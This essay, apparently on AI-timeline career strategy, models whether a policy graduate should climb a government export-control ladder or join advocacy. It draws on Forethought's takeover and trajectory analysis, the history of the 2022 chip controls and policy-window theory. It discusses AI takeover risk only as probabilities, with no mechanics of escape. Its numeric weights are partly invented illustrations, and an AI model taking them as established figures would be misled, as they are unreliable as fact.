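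The slow path wins because its payoff when timelines are medium is 50, which is 25 times the fast path's. Tess's ladder makes her only five times as influential as an advocate. With a 25-fold advantage, her ladder would win even on the DIAL weights if *g* were above about 0.23. At equal odds of short and medium timelines, though, the slow path would win with any payoff above 7. At an 80% chance of short timelines it needs more than 22, so the size of the payoff matters more as that chance rises.

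A 25-fold advantage is not absurd for someone who founds a research field or an organisation that brings in thousands of people, since each recruit can bring in others. It is much harder to believe for someone promoted within an agency, because a senior official has one job and a limited number of decisions to make. In Wildeford's picture of a normal career, seniority raises yearly impact only slightly, if at all. If that were true of Tess, the ladder would lose under almost any weights. The student's model is a good reason not to rule out slow plans in general, but it doesn't support a particular slow plan unless someone can explain where the large payoff would come from.

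### What the models leave out

None of these models includes personal fit. The 80,000 Hours adviser thought that how well a person suits a particular PhD would usually matter more than any forecast of AI's arrival, and the ladder figures give this some support. On the DIAL weights with *g* = 1, Tess would need to be only 22% more effective at the Bureau than the figures above assume for it to match advocacy. Differences that large between a person's best and second-best job are common. At *g* = 0.5 she would need to be 88% more effective, and fit alone probably wouldn't make that much difference. A reader of the adviser's post objected that if AI is forecast to arrive sooner, fewer people should do PhDs, so those who do should be a better fit. Both can be right, because fit can decide most individual cases while the forecast date determines how many borderline ones go each way.

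The models also count everything Tess does as if nobody else would have done it. If she turns down the Bureau, somebody else will write chip rules. If the next candidate would have achieved 80% as much in the senior post, the influence Tess adds falls from 5 to 1, and the ladder no longer has an advantage over an advocacy job that would otherwise stay empty. But advocacy groups also have other applicants, and if the next candidate for the Bureau would have no interest in reducing AI risk, Tess might add nearly the full 5. Correcting for this could favor either job in a given pair, and the correction is often larger than the differences in the tables.

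The model also omits harm, since every influence figure is positive. Officials can write rules that backfire, and senior ones can do so on a larger scale. If four-fifths of Tess's senior influence did good and one-fifth did equal harm per unit, her net influence would be 3 rather than 5, and on plain importance the ladder would need *g* above 0.6. A junior advocate can also do harm, for example by discrediting a good proposal, so the correction should apply to both careers, and it would reduce the largest influence figures most.

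The formula treats each period's work as separate, so what Tess does in 2027 has no effect on what she or anyone else can do in 2033. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives several reasons why the date of work changes its value. Some favour early work, because some tasks must be finished before others can start and early choices can set a field's direction. Others favour waiting, because it is hard to predict what will be useful far ahead. The influence figures could include these effects, but people who fill in a table like Levin's probably think only about the job they would hold in each period, which would undercount early work that others build on later.

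Errors in the inputs may also all lean the same way. Levin takes the capability forecast, the decision-importance figures and much of the case for the leverage multipliers from Greenblatt. If Greenblatt is wrong about how fast AI is moving, all three could be wrong together, and multiplying them compounds the mistake. Averaging in more forecasters helps less when they err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Company leaders were mostly the exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasts could prove too fast next year, but Tess can't assume that the errors will cancel.

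Correlations between inputs can favor the ladder. The worlds in which government still decides after 2036 may also be the worlds in which a senior official has the most to do, for example because her office enforces a treaty. Suppose there is an even chance that government stays in charge and her senior influence is 8, and an even chance that it loses control and her influence would have been 2. Multiplying the chance that government stays in charge by her average influence gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The correct average is 0.5 × 8 = 4, because her influence matters only if government stays in charge. On plain importance, this raises the Bureau's total from 112 to 172, against 80 for advocacy. On the DIAL weights, the Bureau still scores lower, at about 69 against 94 for advocacy.

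## Whether work counts for more if transformative AI comes soon

Tess's ten-year ladder can beat advocacy on decision importance alone, but it loses once Levin's leverage multipliers are applied. The case against long ladders therefore depends heavily on how much her work would change the outcome at each arrival date, apart from how likely each date is. Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival an 80% chance should give both equal weight if the same work does four times as much good when AI comes early.

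The chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow plan pays off reduces the plan's expected value surprisingly little. In *broad timelines* (2026), Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. That is a small loss when a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. On Greenblatt's forecast, the book would lose half its value, which is still less than many people would guess. But Ord adds that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Ord lists rising through the ranks of a government among the slow projects that can pay off, and guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it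 remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

### Greenblatt's reasons for favouring early arrival

Greenblatt answered in a comment on Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, partly because they are more neglected. The first few people to work on a problem usually find the most useful things to do, which leaves less for the thousandth to do. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who prepared for it will be those already at work today. If it arrives in 2035, governments and companies will have had years to notice the problem, and some of them would have done Tess's work without her.

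Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Ord's sketch of 2035 supports this. The United States will have held two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may have gone out of business. China may be making its own advanced chips, partly because American export controls gave it a reason to learn how and it will have had 13 years to do so. This is a problem for Tess, since the same chip rule could reduce risk if AI arrives in 2028 and increase it if AI arrives in 2035. In a footnote to *Timelines to what?*, Levin observes that this problem affects a master's degree less than research aimed at later dates, because only researchers have to guess what the situation will be.

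The third reason is that early arrival is riskier, and Greenblatt thinks most work does more good where there is more risk to reduce. He says this depends on his views about risk, and a standard S-shaped model of effort and success shows why. In that model, a little extra work reduces the risk of disaster, *r*, in proportion to *r*(1 − *r*). If the risk is 30% with early arrival and 10% with late arrival, the same work does 2.3 times as much good in the early case. If the risks are 90% and 50%, it does 2.8 times as much good in the late case. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that people who think disaster is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should concentrate there. Those who think disaster is very likely may do better to work on later dates, where success is achievable.

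Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI comes later, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early. A reporting law passed for 2028 would still be in force in 2035, while a treaty that takes until 2033 to negotiate would not help in 2028. Greenblatt sees little downside in planning for early arrival. Ord is warier, because people who expect transformative AI soon may compromise their values to please whoever is in power, or make predictions that discredit them when the date passes. An official who tells every superior that 2027 is the decisive year will find it harder to be taken seriously in 2031 if that proves wrong.

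Greenblatt doesn't quantify any of this. Levin's threefold bonus is one attempt to, but the reasons would support a 1.5-fold or tenfold bonus almost as well.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, had published a reply to such arguments two months before Greenblatt's comment. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote the reply, which they call a rough research note. They accept that early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, then consider what else differs between three possible dates for automated AI research.

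If transformative AI comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely build it. Progress would then speed up mainly through better software, which can happen fast. Governments would have adopted little AI by then, and no binding international agreement would cover it. The AI safety community would be rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time.

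If transformative AI comes by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, though China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own chips. AI as good as today's will have had a decade to spread, so officials will be used to it. Progress after automation will probably be slower than in the 2027 scenario. If transformative AI comes by 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower still. The safety community will have had twenty extra years to learn and build up resources, but it may have few good ways to spend its money if the field is more crowded or the important work has moved to China.

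Forethought then separates two ways of improving the long-term future. If *p* is the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *v* is the value of the future when people do avoid it, then

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta p \times v, \qquad \text{trajectory impact} = p \times \Delta v$$

An official who gets dangerous models tested before release mostly raises *p*, while one who makes it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help mostly raises *v*. Arguments for focusing on early arrival usually concern only Δ*p*, the reduction in takeover risk. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better.

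### What a future without takeover is worth

Taylor and MacAskill each estimate *v* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier outcomes being good. On their scale, 0 is the value of a future under AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

| Chance that… | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
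| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic, does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The top row combines the risks from the United States and China, which change in opposite directions between 2027 and 2035. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else and a 22% risk that a tiny group then takes control, for a combined risk of about 19%. China adds 5 percentage points, from a 10% chance of a decisive lead and a 50% risk of such a takeover if it gains one. For 2035, the American risk falls to 5.5 points because slower progress gives people more time to stop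 a coup, but the Chinese risk rises to 15 points.

The future is worth about 30% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. Their absolute figures differ by a factor of four or five, mostly because they disagree about how often powerful people have good enough values. But only the ratio matters for choosing between dates. The bottom two probabilities produce most of the gap between 2027 and 2035. The note calls Taylor's numbers for these two "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the last one. Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, although the four entries multiply to 0.16. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the early scenario the most valuable. They care more about the principle that *v* belongs in the calculation than about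 these results.

An official who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for early arrival to offer more leverage. On Taylor's figures, the threshold is 1.3 points. For anyone who accepts Levin's threefold bonus for early work, this correction lowers it to about twofold. That is still well above the 1.2 at which the job beats the master's degree, so the job remains the better choice for takeover work.

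It also doesn't justify Tess spending ten years working her way up. With the bonus cut to two, the Bureau still scores below the advocacy group even if government is certain to stay in charge. The later years are also worth less by Forethought's figures, since avoiding takeover is worth less in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one. According to the note, takeover work has the highest leverage two to ten years after the note appeared, or roughly 2028 to 2036, and Tess would become senior just as that period ended.

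Trajectory work gives her more hope. Forethought thinks people are more likely to avoid takeover if AI comes later, which makes an improvement in *v* more likely to count. It tentatively suggests that people doing such work plan for dates like 2045. But the gain from a later date is limited because *p* cannot exceed 1. If someone thinks humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario, the same improvement can be worth at most 1.25 times as much in a later one. If they put that chance at 20%, the limit is five times, so the argument is much stronger for pessimists.

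It is also unclear whether people could improve *v* by more or less at later dates. They would understand the problems better, but the safety community would probably have less influence over AI projects than its close ties with the leading companies give it now. Forethought expects government control to become more likely over time and thinks the community would find a government project's leaders harder to reach than company executives. That would reduce the influence of people outside government, but Tess, who has a clearance and nine years at the Bureau, might be one of the few people in the community who could reach those leaders.

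### Compounding

Forethought also argues that later arrival gives people time to multiply their resources. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, annual growth of 10% would multiply resources by 2.1, and 25% would multiply them by 6. But a movement can also fade or lose its money. The historical growth rate for committed funds, about 24%, excludes money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

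The same growth, though, makes each additional person matter less. If every doubling of total effort does the same amount of good, one extra worker's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so sixfold growth cuts it to a sixth. Eight years of growth at 15% a year would cut it to about a third, which happens to match Levin's multiplier. Greenblatt's point about neglect and Forethought's point about compounding therefore partly describe the same growth. Because of that growth, people whose work compounds, such as those who recruit and train others, contribute more if transformative AI arrives later, while people who simply do a job well contribute more if it arrives early.

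A government career multiplies too if authority grows fast enough. In the invented figures for the Bureau, Tess's influence rises from 0.2 to 5 in ten years, or about 38% a year. If the field grows by 10% a year, one of her senior years is worth nearly two years of advocacy today. If the field grows by 25%, that senior year is worth only about half a year. These estimates may undervalue her senior years, because a bigger field doesn't create more people with the power to sign a chip rule. More researchers and advocates might even make her more useful by giving her better proposals to adopt.

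### An official, a newcomer and a candidate

The two sides agree about people who can already do useful work. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed policymakers can achieve the extra 30–50% of risk reduction in the early scenario, and thinks they should focus on that scenario. On short timelines, skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money, so another donor's money can't easily replace their work. Funders have more reason than these people to plan for 2035. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of effort should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes later. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the work should be of that kind and how much long-term work can wait. Forethought thinks some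 slow projects need to start now, whenever people expect transformative AI to arrive.

An official who already has authority at the Bureau could change a rule in 2027. By 2035 she may have retired, and other people will probably have taken up the problem. Her early work could easily do more than 1.5 times as much to reduce risk as her later work. Delaney thinks people in key government roles should give more weight to the chance that transformative AI arrives very early, and high-schoolers should give more weight to later dates, even if they all share the same forecast.

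A newcomer who needs two years of preparation and starts in January 2027 won't be ready until January 2029, too late to benefit from the high leverage of work in 2027. Suppose she could instead take a modest job at once, and that preparation would make her 40% more effective afterwards. Suppose also that automated AI research has a 30% chance of arriving at the end of 2027 and otherwise arrives at the end of 2035, and that work after it arrives doesn't count. The job gives her one year of work in the early case and nine in the later one, while preparing gives her none in the early case and the equivalent of 9.8 in the later one. If a future without takeover were worth the same in both cases, the job would be better if a year of work did more than about 1.9 times as much to reduce risk in the early case as in the later one. If the later future is worth 40% more, that threshold rises to 2.6.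 Forethought's correction therefore changes her decision if she thinks the multiplier is about two, but not if she accepts Levin's figure of three.

Delaney suggests acting as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that it has arrived. On Greenblatt's spring forecast, that date is around the start of 2029, so the newcomer would finish preparing just as AI arrived. On Ord's, it is around 2033, which would give her about four working years.

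Forethought gives running for junior office as an example of a plan that suits later arrival, since a seat in a state legislature is often a step towards a more powerful one. Most American states hold legislative elections in even-numbered years, so someone who decides to run now would normally take office around January 2029. By the end of 2035 they could have served three two-year terms or moved up to Congress, but in the 2027 scenario they would still be raising money for their campaign. A sitting state legislator could act sooner. Jurkovic wants people to lobby California's government to pass a law or issue an executive order within 6 to 12 months that would pause or sharply slow AI development, and only people who already hold office can vote for or sign one.

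### With 2027 weeks away

When Forethought published its note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, so someone could still finish a short fellowship and find a job before then. It is now less than 13 months away, and federal hiring and a security clearance could together take all of that time. In the early scenario, officials already in post still have a lot of leverage, but anyone who would need a clearance first has very little.

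Forecasts have also moved earlier. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. This shift makes the early scenario more likely without increasing leverage within it, but it can still change the newcomer's decision. If she raises the chance of early arrival from 30% to 50%, the multiplier needed for the job to be the better choice falls from 2.6 to about 1.1.

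The autumn's evidence about leverage is more mixed. The companies, officials and techniques that would matter in 2027 are mostly known already, as Greenblatt's argument about planning would suggest, but the speed of progress surprised even the forecasters who follow it most closely. The argument from neglect is weaker than it was in the spring because more people are now preparing for early arrival. Mowshowitz worries that some of them have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

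The risk may be so high that ordinary work does little. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Greenblatt and Forethought both compare fixed arrival dates, whereas a pause would change the date. Suppose, with invented odds, that people have a 60% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario and an 80% chance in the 2035 one. On Taylor's values, moving from the 2027 scenario to the 2035 one raises the expected value of the future from about 0.13 to 0.22. An official who raised the chance of such a delay by one percentage point would do as much good as one who cut takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by about 0.4 points. A pause would probably achieve less than that. Forethought's 2035 scenario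 is better partly because AI turns out to be harder to build, which slows progress both before and after automation. A law cannot make AI harder to build, and companies could resume quickly once it lapsed.

The newcomer's prospects also depend on how fast AI advances after AI research is automated. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, on which extra research labour barely helps. But he finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit AI progress to several times today's pace, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". If progress is limited in this way, important decisions could remain for someone who takes up her first post in January 2029, even if AI research is automated in 2027.

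## How newcomers influence policy before they are senior

The value of a government career depends a lot on how much someone can do before she has any rank. If Tess has only a fifth of an advocate's influence while she is junior, ten years at the Bureau look like a poor choice under Levin's DIAL weights. If she has about 70% of it, the Bureau matches the advocacy group even if there is only a 50% chance that government still makes the important decisions after 2036.

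### How a junior person ends up writing the policy

A senator deals with dozens of subjects and has no time to learn most of them. According to 80,000 Hours, politicians therefore rely heavily on people they trust to help them form views. Suppose a senator decides to do something about chip smuggling but doesn't know which chips a bill should cover. She asks her staff, and if they don't know, they phone someone who does. Whoever drafts the bill settles many points that the senator never thinks about, such as whether a limit depends on a chip's speed or on where the buyer is headquartered. Other offices will argue over the draft, but most will edit it rather than write their own.

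An old subject such as tax may have experts who have worked on it for twenty years, but a new one may have nobody with that experience. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) advises readers to become "the person to consult" when a topic starts getting attention, and says this is particularly useful in technical areas, where policy discussions often include few experts. Tess could start by commenting on draft reports and joining internal working groups, until colleagues began sending her their questions. They would also have to like and trust her. People trying to enter a new policy area in Washington often have 20 to 30 informal conversations first.

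A newcomer can influence what a policy says, but someone else usually decides whether it is adopted. On 7 May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that President Trump was considering an executive order on AI. Two weeks later, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described how David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had helped talk him out of signing one, so any work done on the text in April had not become policy.

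Wording can matter a great deal when a policy is going to happen anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks getting the details right and drafting language that holds up is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

### Expertise in a year

Wildeford's claim that a newcomer can become a top expert in some niche within 12 months is plausible if the niche is small enough. Someone who reads one paper every working day can read 150 in about seven months, but she then has to add something new, and officials have to notice it.

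Saif Khan comes close to being a documented case of a newcomer influencing policy before becoming senior. *Saif M. Khan*, a profile from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists a first memo on AI chips in December 2019. The memo identified chokepoints through which the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking technology. Reports on the semiconductor supply chain and testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee followed. By 2021, one to two years after the memo, Khan was in the Biden administration.

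But Khan already had a master's degree in physics and ten years' experience as an intellectual property lawyer, some of it at Hewlett-Packard. A year is enough to learn export controls if you already understand physics and contracts. Tess has a policy degree, so she would probably do better with a question where the hard part is understanding how agencies work. Khan's subject also became important at the right moment, and someone who learned as quickly but picked a different subject in 2019 might still be unknown.

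The field was also smaller then. An older careers guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, says that until recently it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in it. The field's small size helped those who could do that. Tess has more jobs to apply for but also far more competitors, so she would need a narrower question. New questions keep appearing, such as how companies should run experiments on unreleased models.

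### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Much of the plan came from people who had been at think tanks two years earlier. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the controls back to the first Trump administration. In 2020, that administration used an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, to stop companies anywhere in the world from supplying Huawei with goods made using American technology. Chris McGuire, then leading research at a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security, saw that the United States now had a chokepoint and a legal tool for exploiting it. The commission recommended controls in 2021. Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had co-written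 reports at CSET with a similar message.

By 2021, all four had joined the administration, along with Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Most of them were not newcomers in Tess's sense.

| Person | Earlier experience | Post under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon speechwriter, National Security Council (NSC) director, Brookings, CSET | NSC coordinator for technology and national security |
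| Jason Matheny | Head of the intelligence agencies' research arm; founder of CSET | Senior White House technology posts, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; head of a CSET project | White House technology adviser, later leading AI policy from the Chief of Staff's office |
| Saif Khan | Lawyer; CSET research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, later adviser to the Commerce Secretary |

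Chhabra first worked in government in 2013, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. The OECD's profile *Jason Matheny* shows that Matheny was already running large organisations. Buchanan and Khan had less experience of government, but each arrived with a professional reputation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university. This arrangement avoids much of the ordinary hiring process, but it depends on an insider who knows whom to ask for.

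Biden approved the controls in early 2022, only about a year after Matheny arrived, and the rule came out some months later. The decision to act came from senior officials, who had told the group to start on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed these controls. But the final plan also covered the AI chips themselves and used the foreign direct product rule to bind companies in other countries, which made it a much bigger policy than one limited to American equipment. One industry analyst said the ban on AI chips was among the biggest surprises.

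Some controls on China would probably have come anyway, since both parties wanted them and the legal authority already existed. The analysts more likely affected their scope and timing. Timing mattered because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip.

It is hard to be more precise about who deserves the credit. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. Semafor, according to the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan one of the key architects. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, described Sullivan the same way. All three could be right, but adding up the influence that each biography claims would count some of it more than once.

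The details also went wrong, which shows how much they matter. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits, and Commerce took a year to ban them. When agencies debated the new limit in 2023, Commerce reportedly proposed allowing a chip about as good as the A800, and lost to three other agencies and the White House. A junior official at the Bureau could have supplied the figures for that debate but would not have had a vote.

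### The 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of large models to share their safety tests with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). The push again came from the top. Biden's chief of staff told ABC News that the president had directed the team to "move fast and pull every lever" (*Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*). Buchanan was among the staff who had to carry out that instruction. By then he was working for the Chief of Staff's office and led many of the administration's AI initiatives, according to his host at an event held by the think tank CSIS (2024).

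RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the government, contributed to section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rules. Matheny had run RAND since July 2022. How much RAND contributed is disputed. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson spoke of initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and wanted RAND's role to look large, and RAND had reasons to play it down.

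Cruz also notes that the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official made in testimony to Congress. This overlap doesn't settle whether RAND influenced the order, because the official testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before the signing, when much of the order had presumably been written. RAND may have been repeating in public what it had already told the White House, or recommending things it knew were coming.

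The order is weak evidence about junior people, because the known contributors were well established by then. It is better evidence that an overworked White House will accept text from specialists it trusts. It also shows that such text can have lasting effects. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. By then, agencies had completed about 85% of what it required, according to Longterm Wiki's *EO 14110*. The order's reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California legislators used the same threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025.

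### New teams in London and Brussels

The British government built a technical AI team almost from scratch in 2023. It created a Frontier AI Taskforce that spring, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It hired technology specialists on contracts, so they didn't have to go through the competitions for permanent officials.

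A new team has no queue for promotion, and the first person who knows how to test a model may design the tests that later colleagues use. Early-career researchers have joined both bodies. *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists both among its alumni's destinations, and GovAI's *Research Scholar* mentions a past scholar who supported British policymaking on a government secondment. Neither page gives numbers or describes what those people changed.

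The two teams also offered different kinds of influence. The British institute started without legal power to stop a release, so its researchers' findings mattered only if companies or ministers acted on them. In Brussels, the AI Act already placed duties on the makers of the most powerful models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The AI Office ran the process in which outside experts wrote the code, so fairly new staff helped work out obligations that were already law.

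### Speaking through a principal

Policy fellows are more like Tess than a professor or a former lawyer is. In October 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI with the help of three other senators. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), citing Politico's reporting, says each of those three senators had a fellow paid for by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) working on AI or a closely related subject. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, lists among its successes that its fellows helped organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman and helped draft a House report on tech monopolies, though "helped" could mean a large or a small contribution.

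The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one fellow, a data scientist, researched export controls at the Bureau itself and then received an offer to stay in government. Tess could therefore work on chip rules before being promoted. Another fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Congress left the proposal out of that year's final defence bill, so any influence the fellow had was on the text of a proposal that did not pass.

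Horizon says its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". That is a good defence against the charge that donors are buying policy, but it also means fellows are limited in what they can do. If Tess's senator wants a bill on deepfakes, Tess will write one. She might persuade the senator to add a clause about testing, but she can't publish a dissent if the senator refuses. Critics quoted in both articles still call the funding a conflict of interest, and an office that worries about such stories may keep its fellow away from the bills she most wants to work on.

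### When the team disappears

The group behind the chip controls had influence because the White House wanted their expertise. In April 2025, Trump fired the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, whom he had appointed only months earlier, and the administration later closed the whole directorate. In July the State Department shut its office for emerging technology and fired the career officials there. The Wire China reports that the Bureau has lost at least 30% of the staff who work on export policy and licences. The administration drafted major measures, including controls on chip design software, without involving the Bureau's staff.

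A junior analyst there in 2025 could have been the country's best expert on chip design software and still had no part in the rule. Permanent status would have done more to protect her salary than to give her influence. But the same administration gave newcomers a chance elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former think-tank researcher, joined the White House in the spring of 2025, became a lead writer of its AI Action Plan and left in August, a month after the plan appeared. The plan recommended new restrictions on parts for chipmaking equipment. That summer, the administration also reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

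### The odds of being the person consulted

Most junior officials will never have an episode like these. Suppose that one in ten immediately becomes the person consulted, with the influence of 5 that Tess would otherwise reach after ten years, while the rest stay at 0.2. The average is then 0.68, almost enough for the Bureau to match the advocacy group if there are even odds that government stays in charge. If it is one in fifty, the average is only about 0.3 and the Bureau clearly loses. One in ten looks too optimistic for a graduate straight from a master's, since even Khan had already worked for a decade. An advocate can also become the person consulted, which would raise the figure the Bureau has to match.

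These averages also cover only people who get hired. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that American hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis, and that the exchange law Matheny used excludes people at for-profit companies, including the leading AI labs. This makes the few specialists already in government more valuable in a crisis, but it doesn't help applicants who are still waiting, and many applicants are never hired. Tess has offers, but someone who spends most of 2027 on failed applications loses part of the period with the highest DIAL weight, unless she has a useful job in the meantime.

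## How crises open brief chances to change policy

Even a well-informed newcomer changes little in a year when nobody with authority is trying to act on her subject. The value of Tess's preparation therefore depends on policy windows, which are short periods, often after a crisis, when an issue has enough attention for major policy change to pass.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The usual theory of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who spent the late 1970s interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), first published in 1984, explains why officials suddenly take up an idea that has been around for years.

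In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. A problem gets attention when a disaster happens, a statistic worsens or an existing programme visibly fails. Specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks revise and combine proposals for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A window for change opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes leaders willing to act. If someone then attaches a workable proposal to the problem, a major change can pass.

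Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most policy windows close before anyone can use them, often because attention has moved to a different problem. People can also disagree about what the problem is. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say multiple streams theory applies to situations that people can interpret in more than one way. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws could be seen as a problem for banks, for spies or for the company that built it, and each interpretation makes a different agency responsible. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, therefore lists framing the problem among the skills of people who get proposals adopted.

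Cairney also complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially, which is easy to do because its concepts are loose. Finding a window after a law has passed is much easier than seeing one coming. The theory also explains little about what happens after adoption. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successful once a government formally adopts it, but much of Tess's work at the Bureau would start at that point.

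### From the event to the law

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 attacks | Executive order freezing terrorist groups' assets | 12 days |
| 11 September 2001 attacks | PATRIOT Act, expanding surveillance | About six weeks |
| Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, on meatpacking (1906) | Meat safety law | Four months |
| Surgeon General's report on smoking (January 1964) | Law requiring warnings on cigarette packets (July 1965) | 18 months |
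| Surgeon General's report on smoking (January 1964) | Law banning cigarette advertising on television and radio (April 1970) | Just over six years |

Most of these cases come from 80,000 Hours, which gives nine years for the advertising law, though the dates are just over six years apart. The list includes only events that led to a law, so it can't show how often a shock doesn't lead to one.

The fast responses used proposals that already existed. The Justice Department had wanted many of the PATRIOT Act's powers for years, and Congress had refused some of them in the 1990s. In 1906, Congress passed a general food and drug law on the same day as the meat law. Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, had campaigned for one for more than twenty years. Sinclair had written his novel to help meatpacking workers, but it led to a law about meat instead. Tobacco policy changed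 more slowly, partly because a rich industry fought every step.

### Who governments consulted about COVID-19

80,000 Hours says the pandemic turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight, but names nobody. The best-known cases are more mixed.

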